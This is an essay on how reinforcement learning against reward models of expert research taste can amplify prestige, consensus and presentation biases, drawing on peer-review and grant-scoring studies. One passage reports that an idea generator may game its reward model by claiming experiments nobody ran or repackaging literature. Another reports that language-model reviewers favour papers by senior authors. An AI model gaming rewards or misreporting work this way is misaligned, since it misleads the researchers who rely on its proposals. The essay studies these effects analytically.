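# How Optimizing Against Models of Expert Research Preferences Amplifies Consensus and Prestige Biases

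## How a model of experts' research preferences is trained and used

Given a topic or the abstract of a published paper, a language model can propose a research question and a plan for answering it. Most methods for improving these proposals change the prompt, the papers the model reads or the number of drafts it writes, but not the model itself. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into five families. Only one, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, alters the model.

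Reinforcement learning shifts a model toward outputs that score highly, so it needs a source of scores. In mathematics or programming, a checker can supply them. Nobody can check a research proposal that way without doing the research, so developers instead use a second model, called the reward model, trained on researchers' judgments. The language model being trained is the idea generator (the "policy" in technical papers), and the same model before this training is the base generator. Besides expertise, researchers' judgments may reflect a preference for prestigious names, accepted views, fashionable topics and polished prose, and a generator trained to score well with the reward model may acquire the same preferences.

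In a simple case, a senior researcher reads a few thousand pairs of proposals and picks the project in each pair that she would rather see carried out. A reward model learns to predict her choices. An idea generator then writes thousands of proposals, which the reward model scores and the researcher never reads. Training makes high-scoring proposals more likely, until the generator's proposals outscore those of its earlier version in most comparisons.

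*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement close to this one. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and each judge had a separate reward model and generator. The arrangement differs only in that the researchers weren't senior and the judges rated ideas instead of picking winners.

### Research taste, and why anyone would train it

What the researcher supplies is usually called research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written proposals, describes it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include designing experiments and interpreting their results. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, describe it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and formally define impact as the number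 of citations a paper is expected to receive over time.

These definitions obscure a disagreement over whether good taste means agreeing with experts or picking research that turns out well. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models' choices with the future directions that papers' authors recommended, without assuming the authors were right. Research value is what a piece of research would contribute if somebody carried it out, which is different from how raters score the proposal.

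The practical reason to train models in research taste is that judgment has become the scarce input. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI agent can propose far more machine-learning experiments than it can run, since a single evaluation may occupy graphics processors for days. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, a researcher with twice the experimental taste reaches a given result with half the computing time. Tong and colleagues add that the people with taste are mostly experienced and each know a few specialised fields. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) argues that much AI safety work concerns the risks of future systems, where no test can settle whether a proposal was good, yet researchers may need to automate that work to keep up.

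Models already do well at research whose results are easy to measure. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, which fix the research problem in advance and give quick feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best human expert (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Models are worse than researchers at predicting which proposals experts prefer. When Baig and colleagues asked models which of two safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. That gap is an obvious reason to collect researchers' judgments and train models on them.

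### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on training from human feedback, calls the backbone of reward modeling. Every proposal gets a score $r$. The probability that the judge prefers proposal A to proposal B depends only on the difference between their scores:

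$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two proposals have equal scores, the judge picks each half the time. If A scores 0.5 points higher, the judge picks it 62% of the time, rising to 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the researcher's actual choices as probable as possible.

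Suppose the expert leans slightly toward fashionable topics. Between two proposals of equal merit, she picks the fashionable one 62% of the time, and she might never notice the habit. A well-fitted reward model will then add about 0.5 to the score of any proposal on a fashionable topic. That counts exactly as much as half a point for a better experimental design, and the total doesn't show which of the two a proposal's points came from. Lambert objects more generally that a reward model combines many features into one number, including tone, format, length, the annotator's psychology and the interface used for labeling. He also notes that people's preferences drift during labeling and change with the framing of the question, which a fixed score can't represent.

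Some systems don't use the Bradley-Terry formula. Gu and colleagues fit their reward models to numerical ratings and to the ranking of up to five candidate ideas at once. The reward model of Tong and colleagues compares two ideas, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one, without giving either a score.

### Pushing the generator toward high scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-*n*. The generator writes *n* proposals, say eight, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The generator itself doesn't change, and a larger *n* makes the selection stricter. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system for discovering algorithms, uses a cut-off instead. It drops any idea whose predicted peer-review rating is 5.5 or lower before spending computing time on it. When the researchers checked 151 rejected ideas, 108 had failed to execute and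 43 had run successfully, so the filter avoided much wasted effort but also threw out some workable ideas.

Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the generator. Both Gu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request, the generator writes a group of proposals (eight, in Gu and colleagues' case). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each proposal's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes proposals with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Because Tong and colleagues' reward model only predicts which of two proposals is better, they compare every pair in the group and use the share of comparisons each proposal wins as its reward. In a group of eight, that would mean 28 comparisons, and a proposal that won six of its seven would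 get a reward of 0.86.

The division removes the absolute size of a proposal's lead, so GRPO rewards its standing within the group. If three of eight equally good proposals are on the fashionable topic and get its half-point bonus, they score about +1.3 after the subtraction and division, and the other five score about −0.8. A bonus of 0.05 would produce the same scores, although in a real group, differences in merit would usually outweigh such a small bonus.

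Without a constraint, this process would push the generator toward whatever scores well, including gibberish. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, based on the KL divergence of the optimized generator's output distribution from the base generator's. This divergence is the average, over proposals the optimized generator writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each proposal has become. A proposal whose probability has risen from one in a thousand to one in ten contributes the logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Training multiplies the average by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. A larger weight keeps the optimized generator closer to the base generator, even when moving further away would raise the score.

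The optimization strength, β, is the inverse of that weight, so a higher β means that training pushes harder. (Tong and colleagues, like many others, write β for the weight itself, so a higher β in their formulas means weaker optimization.) A closed-form formula gives how far a given β moves a given preference, and much of the later analysis depends on it.

### Whose judgment the labels record

So far the labels have come from one person saying what she prefers. Most real systems get their labels less directly, and it isn't always clear that those labels should be called "expert preference".

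Individual ratings are the simplest kind of label. A qualified person scores how much she likes an idea, on a scale from −2 to 2 in Gu and colleagues' study. The weakness of these labels is that experts differ. In a study by Baig and colleagues, ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals. At first, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the pairs talked over their disagreements, the figure rose to 68%, counting only judgments held with strong confidence. A reward model fitted to one researcher's ratings may therefore capture little beyond that researcher's own preferences.

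Peer-review scores combine the judgments of several people. Yu and colleagues trained their reward model on 24,445 review records from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to predict a submission's average rating from its abstract. On 100 later submissions, the model correctly identified whether the rating was above 5.5 in 72% of cases, while three researchers given the same task managed 65%. Reviewers' scores can also be used directly in training a generator. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a system in which a model that imitates reviewers' scores supplies the reward for another model that writes manuscripts. These scores are still expert preferences, since referees read and judged the work, but the referees were judging whether a conference should accept a finished paper, not whether an unstarted project deserves a year of somebody's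 time.

Training on citations doesn't require asking anyone to judge papers. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and labeled the more-cited paper as the better one. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) likewise trains an idea generator against a learned reward for impact. A citation count combines many small decisions by authors who were writing about something else. It surely reflects how useful the paper was, but also who had heard of it.

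Journal tiers are a similar trace. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted the journals of eight disciplines into four tiers and trained models to predict the tier from a short pitch, with the authors, journal, methods and results removed. They prefer tiers to citations because, they argue, venue prestige and author networks distort citation counts. The objection is fair, but a journal's tier is its standing in the field, so their labels also reflect prestige. They call tiers an imperfect proxy for quality.

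One result suggests how far such traces can be from what experts think. In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members did the same task. Their majority vote named the right tier for 41.6% of pitches, compared with 59.2% for the best trained model. If tiers recorded the preferences of people like these editors, the editors should have done better. Part of the gap may come from having only about three ratings per pitch, and from how much the pitches left out.

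Labels can also come from measured results instead of opinion. Despite their name, the "preference models" of Foster and colleagues predict which candidate solution will perform best when run. This approach works only where a run produces a meaningful score in reasonable time.

### Expert bias and fitting error

A reward model's scores can part from research value in two places, and the remedies for them have little in common.

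Fitting error is the difference between the reward model's scores and the judgments of the experts it imitates. Gu and colleagues' reward models agreed with the researcher they imitated on the order of pairs of ideas 77% of the time for one PhD rater and 80% for the other. The remaining disagreement combines fitting error with any inconsistency in the ratings. Fitting error is sometimes systematic. Baig and colleagues found that general-purpose models, when predicting researchers' choices, gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test used only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

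Expert bias is a systematic difference between the experts' judgments and research value. The senior researcher's extra half point for fashionable topics is an example, provided that fashionable projects would contribute no more than the others. If topics are fashionable because they are promising, the half point reflects expertise. Suppose it is a bias and the reward model learns it exactly, with no fitting error. Testing the model on new choices of hers would not reveal the bias, and correcting the half point would lower the model's measured accuracy. Collecting more of her choices reduces fitting error, but it also makes the model reproduce her bias more exactly.

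Much of the worry about reward models is that they fit preferences inaccurately. Gu and colleagues warn that a generator may earn high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims of experiments that nobody ran, without producing anything better in the eyes of the researcher whose preferences the reward model learned. But if polish also sways the researcher, a reward model that favors it fits her preferences accurately.

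### The argument in four premises

Lambert asserts that, with human feedback in general, systematic biases pass from preference data into the model and excessive optimization amplifies them. The argument has four premises when applied to research ideas.

1. Experts' judgments of research carry systematic bias. The candidates are prestige bias (favor for work because of its authors, institution or venue), consensus bias (favor for ideas that fit accepted views or current fashion, beyond what their research value warrants) and presentation bias (favor for fluent, confident or promotional wording with the content held fixed).
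2. Reward models trained on those judgments learn the bias along with the expertise.
3. Optimization amplifies it, so that the favored features appear in generated ideas more often than in the base generator's, and a lean that was mild in the judges becomes strong in the output.
4. The usual safeguards, such as the KL penalty, do not remove it, because they guard against fitting error or against drifting too far from the base generator.

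If all four premises hold, a generator trained on the taste of good researchers could propose safer and more conventional work than those researchers would have chosen themselves. The premises depend on one another. Optimization can't amplify a bias that the reward model hasn't learned, and the reward model can't learn a bias from experts who don't have it, although it might still acquire one through fitting error.

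## How well expert judgments predict the value of research

What a reward model can learn about research value depends on what is in the expert judgments it is trained on. The reliability of those judgments is how much judges agree about the same piece of work. Their predictive validity is how well the scores predict how the work turns out. Disagreement means that at least some judges are wrong, but high reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity, because judges can all make the same mistake.

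### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Reviewers agree only weakly. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34, where 0 means no relation between reviewers' scores and 1 means perfect agreement. For grant applications, *The effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* puts the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.2 to 0.5. The causes of this disagreement are hard to find. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, searched 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for links between disagreement and factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity, and found mostly small effects.

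The grant-scoring study treats a score as true quality plus random error, which leaves no room for a bias that reviewers share. With one added, reviewer $j$'s score for proposal $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the proposal's research value, $b_i$ is the shared bias (such as the half point for a fashionable topic), and $e_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own error. Averaging over $k$ reviewers divides the variance of the errors by $k$ but leaves $b_i$ unchanged. With a thousand reviewers, the typical error falls to about 3% of a single reviewer's, but the fashionable proposal still gets its half point.

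Suppose reliability is 0.34, as in the journal studies, and half of the variance that reviewers share is bias unrelated to research value (the one-half is invented for this example). One reviewer's scores would then correlate 0.41 with research value. Averaging ten reviewers would raise the correlation to 0.65, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.70, but adding more reviewers could never raise it above 0.71. The average scores of two panels of a hundred would still correlate 0.98 with each other. The real share of bias can't be estimated from agreement data, because reviewers agree more when they share a bias, just as they do when they all recognize quality.

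Fitting a reward model to thousands of judgments has much the same effect as averaging them. Reviewers' idiosyncratic reactions to individual proposals tend to cancel out, while biases that recur across judgments remain.

### Two committees for the same papers

The best evidence on reliability in machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as program chairs. They split the reviewers into two independent committees and assigned both a random sample of about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed review, the committees reached different decisions on 43, or 25.9%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 37.5%. One committee accepted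 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half of its program, though Cortes and Lawrence's analysis allows the share of papers surviving a rerun to be as low as 38% or a little above 60%.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The committees, who didn't know which papers had a duplicate, disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Counting borderline decisions as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. Agreement was lowest for the top papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the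 other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

A newer study, *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), used public ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees reviewing each paper. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. This is exploratory work by a single independent researcher, and its method underestimates disagreement. With four reviewers per paper, it estimated 21.9% disagreement in a case where the 2021 experiment had found 26.6% (the 23.0% figure recalculated without withdrawn papers). Huang suggests that one cause is that reviewers move their scores closer together after seeing one another's during discussion, and the statistical model wrongly attributes the resulting agreement to paper quality.

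Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the 2014 scores is similarly ambiguous. After removing each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, they found that about half of the remaining variance was common to reviewers and half was specific to individual reviewers. They call the common half "objective quality", but it also includes any bias the reviewers shared. They recognize that agreement isn't correctness, since two committees that accepted papers for the length of their reference lists would agree and both be wrong. They also argue that if a conference must make errors, inconsistent ones may be preferable because they don't shut out the same kind of paper every time. A single reward model lacks that protection, because if it undervalues some kind of proposal, it does so on every draft it scores.

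### Scores against later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was effectively zero, at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

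Later figures for accepted papers are also mostly low. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports 0.148 for ICLR and between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. The exception is *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which reports 0.568 for a sample of ICLR papers, with 0.43 among the accepted papers and 0.41 among the rejected ones. It also cites an earlier analysis of ICLR 2020 that found 0.17 for accepted posters and 0.22 for rejected or withdrawn papers. Because the other results are much weaker, it seems safest to treat 0.57 as the top of the plausible range.

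These correlations would be higher if they were calculated across all submissions. Scores largely decide which papers get in, so accepted papers have similar scores, which lowers the correlation between score and impact. Suppose scores and later impact follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation among accepted papers is then 0.27. If the correlation across all submissions is 0.3 instead, it falls to 0.15 among accepted papers but only to 0.22 among rejected ones, whose scores are more spread out.

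That last figure matches what Cortes and Lawrence found for rejected papers. This rough calculation predicts 0.15 for their accepted papers, about two standard errors above the 0.05 they observed. Restricted range could therefore explain much, but perhaps not all, of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Restricted range also lowers measured reliability. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low agreement had examined only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, and that agreement was better over the full range.

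Citations mostly measure how much other authors used a paper, not whether it changed the direction of a field. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of disruptiveness computed from the citation network. The correlation was within 0.005 of zero. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the top tenth for disruptiveness (10.3% against 9.5%). This null result could mean that reviewers don't recognize disruptive work or that the measure is poor, and the paper includes no independent test to distinguish between these explanations.

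### The dispute over NIH scores

Grant panels are a closer match for a reward model than conference reviewers are, because they judge work that hasn't been done yet. In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analyzed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in their analysis, grants with a panel score one standard deviation worse went on to receive 15% fewer citations. They also led to 14% fewer patents that built on the work, and the number of high-impact papers was 19% lower. These estimates controlled for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution, so the panels seemed to add information that a CV couldn't provide.

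Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalyzed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and found that the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variance in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

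The two results are compatible because citations vary so much from grant to grant. In Li and Agha's data, the mean was 291 per grant and the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 15% of the mean, about 44 citations, is easy to detect across 130,000 grants but nearly useless for choosing between two applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels may be able to identify the top 2% and the weak applications but have almost no ability to tell apart those in between, where the funding cut-off usually falls.

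Restricting the range to the top 20% was bound to weaken the correlation, so Fang and colleagues haven't shown that panels are poor judges of applications in general. But the restriction suits their purpose, since funders decide within that range. It is also relevant to an optimized idea generator, because training pushes the generator's proposals toward the top of the score range, where there is the least evidence that experts can tell good proposals from better ones.

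### Reputation and fashion in the yardstick

Nearly all of this evidence measures research value by citations, which don't depend on merit alone. One reason is what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which established researchers receive more credit because they are established. If both panels and citing authors favor famous applicants, scores will correlate with citations even if nobody has judged the ideas well. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises this as another possible explanation for the panels' apparent success with the top 2%.

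Li and Agha's controls address part of this problem. Without controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer citations. Controlling for field, year, and the applicant's record and institution reduced that only to 15%, so measured reputation explains a small part of the link. The effect of fashion is harder to remove. Li and Agha compared applications within the same panel and year, but a panel can still favor a currently popular topic, and so can researchers writing papers over the next few years.

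Citation counts can also make reviewers look like worse judges of research than they are. NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers in 2021, but anyone who cites a published paper can see who wrote it. Reputation may therefore raise a paper's citations without having raised its review score, which weakens the correlation between the two. Recognition that comes after the citations are counted also weakens it.

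Clear writing may also affect citation counts. In the 2014 data, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations (0.25), well ahead of their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether clarity makes the research more useful or only more noticeable. Testing against citations would not reveal any of these problems in a reward model that learns directly from citation counts, like that of Tong and colleagues.

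### Judging ideas before anyone carries them out

Instead of relying on citations, researchers can carry out the ideas and look at the results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 natural-language processing researchers, without saying whether a human expert or a language model had written it. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, wrote the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers on nearly the same 1–10 scales that earlier reviewers had used for the ideas alone.

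| Mean score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas were significantly ahead on all four scales. Afterward they were behind on all four, although these differences weren't statistically significant with the 43 ideas as the unit of analysis. A reward model trained on the earlier scores would have learned to prefer the kind of idea the AI produced, which on average had no advantage once executed.

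The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work and scored it on that assumption. Reviewers who saw results noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and weak experiments. Some proposals also included more work than anyone would carry out. Reviewers were excited about one AI idea largely because it planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts as judges, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the overall finding.

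Within each group, scores given before execution were poor predictors of scores given after it. The correlation for the overall score was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among AI ideas, and the correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.32. With about twenty ideas in each group, these correlations are very uncertain and can't rule out a moderate positive relationship. The later scores are also opinions, though they are based on actual results.

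In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested predictions against benchmark results rather than opinion. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. Twenty-five experts, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 48.9%, about the same as chance. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 60.0%. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search the literature, got 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be as high as 63%, and the model's lead over their majority vote is seven pairs.

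On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people tossed coins and each person's own toss counted toward the majority, as the experts' votes did. The judgments the experts shared didn't help them predict the results, and some of what they shared was probably bias. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex method had lost, and found that the mathematics often misled the experts but not the model.

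The descriptions did contain usable information. The trained model was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, while models without the training did no better than chance. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs built from unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1% accuracy with a much smaller model and a separate collection of benchmark results, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Both trained models learned from outcomes, so their accuracy doesn't show what a model could learn from experts' preferences. Benchmark results also measure only one kind of research value, the one that is easiest to measure.

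### How much signal a reward model can inherit

A reward model trained on judgments of finished papers or full grant applications can probably learn to recognize weak work and, on average, to give somewhat higher scores to work with better outcomes. It might even do this more consistently than any one reviewer, by averaging out noise. There is much less evidence that it could learn to rank good proposals against one another before anyone has carried them out, because experts haven't shown that they can. The two studies of unexecuted ideas are small and come from natural-language processing, so experts may do better in other fields.

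Even a weak signal is useful when ideas are easy to generate. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the winning score in best-of-*n* with eight proposals will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.2 between score and research value, the chosen proposal's expected value is 0.28 standard deviations above average. The same calculation applies to any other trait that correlates with the score. If fashionableness correlates with it at 0.3, choosing the best of eight raises expected fashionableness by 0.43 standard deviations, about 1.5 times the gain in research value.

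## Prestige and affiliation in judgments of research

Prestige bias is easier to test than consensus or presentation bias, because an experimenter can change the author's name on a paper without changing anything else. Most such experiments find that a famous name helps. It is less obvious how a reward model could learn this preference, since the proposals it scores usually don't include a name.

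### One paper under different names

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote a paper with his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name on it. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. Smith had 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42, according to *What's in a name?*, a set of slides by team member Palan. Both men worked at Chapman University, so their employer's standing can't explain the difference.

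Names also affected who agreed to review. *Pandora's Box*, which summarizes the study, reports that the team invited 3,300 researchers. The acceptance rate was 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. People who accept because they admire an author may also judge his work favorably, so the team compared versions of the paper among reviewers whose invitation had named nobody, and randomly assigned each of them a version.

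That is strong evidence that the name changed the verdicts on this paper. But few authors are Nobel laureates, and comparing one pair of names can't show what effect a more ordinary difference in reputation would have. Reviewers also knew they were in an experiment and that the paper would get more than the usual two or three reviews, which may have made them less careful. And the experiment doesn't show which group judged the paper most accurately.

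*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a related test that Okike and colleagues ran in 2016. With an orthopedics journal's help, they sent 256 reviewers a fabricated manuscript by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who could see the names were significantly more favorable. No version carried unknown names, so the test can't show whether reviewers penalize authors who aren't famous.

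A 1982 study by Peters and Ceci is weaker evidence of prestige bias than its reputation suggests. They resubmitted twelve published articles to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognized three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any articles under the original names, and reviewers agree with each other so little that the journals might have rejected many of those too.

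### Hiding names at conferences

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two halves, and only one half could see authors and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half, though a few received only three reviews. They estimated how much an author's status raised the odds of a favorable score from a reviewer who could see it, controlling for the scores from the two who couldn't. The last column of the table applies each result to a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favorable score.

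| Status of an author | Papers | Odds multiplied by | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 41% |
| Famous (100 papers, at least 3 at earlier WSDMs) | 81 | 1.63 | 35% |
| Works at a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 34% |

A famous author adds 0.49 on the logarithmic scale that reward models use, almost the same as the half point that the senior researcher in the earlier example gave to fashionable topics. The comparison is loose because WSDM's reviewers judged papers one at a time instead of in pairs.

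These estimates may be too high. The two blind reviewers' quality scores correlated at only 0.38, which implies that about 45% of the variance in their average was noise. Controlling for this average therefore leaves some real differences in quality uncontrolled, and if famous authors submit better papers, the estimated effect of fame includes part of that difference. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review. Those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favored papers from top universities and companies, so some probably reviewed people whose work they already liked. The experiment also ended before the discussions and final decisions.

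Other results are more mixed. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Seeing the names made no significant difference for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, but it helped those at mid-ranked institutions. Affiliation may also matter less than a famous name. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* examined how reviewers rate abstracts and found only weak evidence that an author's country or institution affected the ratings.

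ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, found no change in the overall relation between authors' prestige and their scores. They then divided the papers into thirds by the authors' citations. Scores fell for the top third and didn't change significantly for the others. Acceptance rates barely changed, probably because most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. Splitting the data after a null result makes a chance finding more likely. Comparing two years also can't rule out other causes, although scores stayed level between 2018 and 2019, when names were hidden both years.

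Reviewers also disagreed more after the change. Sun and colleagues suggest that names had given them an easy cue to agree on. If so, reviewers had agreed partly because they responded to prestige in the same way, and averaging more reviews would not have removed that effect.

### When a good record is good evidence

A reviewer might defend these habits by pointing out that people who have done good work tend to do more of it. Reading a paper gives only a rough idea of its value, so ignoring the author's record discards information.

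The better a reviewer can judge the paper itself, the less weight she should give to the author's record. Suppose that papers by authors with strong records are on average 0.3 standard deviations better than other papers (an invented figure). By Bayes' theorem, a reviewer with a reliability of 0.34, the average for journals, should put about a third of the weight on her own reading and two-thirds on the average for papers by similar authors. If two papers seem equally good to her, she should rate the one by the stronger author 0.2 standard deviations higher. With a reliability of 0.8, the justified difference would be only 0.06. A bonus up to the justified difference brings her judgments closer to research value, but anything beyond it is a bias that takes them further away.

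Some reviewers seem to rely on reputation for what they can't judge themselves. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) analyzed 5,050 ICLR submissions and found that less confident reviewers were more likely to give high scores to well-known authors and low scores to little-known ones. The calculation supports giving reputation more weight when confidence is lower, but it doesn't show whether these reviewers gave it too much.

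In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 ICLR submissions with scores near the acceptance threshold, where an area chair makes the final decision. At equal scores, chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors had posted a public preprint before the decision, which could reveal their identities, and 0.2 points for the rest. Under a stricter test, the overall gap was indistinguishable from chance in the 2019–2025 data, but a 2.8-point gap in 2026 was not.

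Accepted low-prestige papers received slightly fewer citations, by 0.07 standard deviations, than other accepted papers with the same scores, even after an adjustment for the authors' earlier citations. If chairs had demanded more of low-prestige papers, the ones they accepted should have turned out better than the others. The citation gap could mean that chairs used prestige as an accurate guide to quality, which economists call statistical discrimination, or that the papers were equally good and famous institutions attracted more readers. Ibrahim and colleagues say that their test can't prove equal treatment.

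Past work helps a funder judge whether a team will deliver, but an idea generator has no track record. If strong groups write better proposals on average, a reward model can learn to give higher scores to proposals that read like theirs, and the generator can then raise its score by imitating the wording. An inference from wording to quality that was accurate for human authors may therefore become a bias when the model applies it to generated text.

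### Language models as reviewers

Language models also supply training labels, as three of Gu and colleagues' five judges did, so it matters how they respond to reputation. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to rate 600 ICLR submissions. Each model rated every paper without an author line, and again with a line describing the author as less established, mid-career, or a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Four of the models gave average ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a senior researcher rather than less established, including 0.5 for Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Ratings run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so half a point is equivalent to moving one paper in four up a step.

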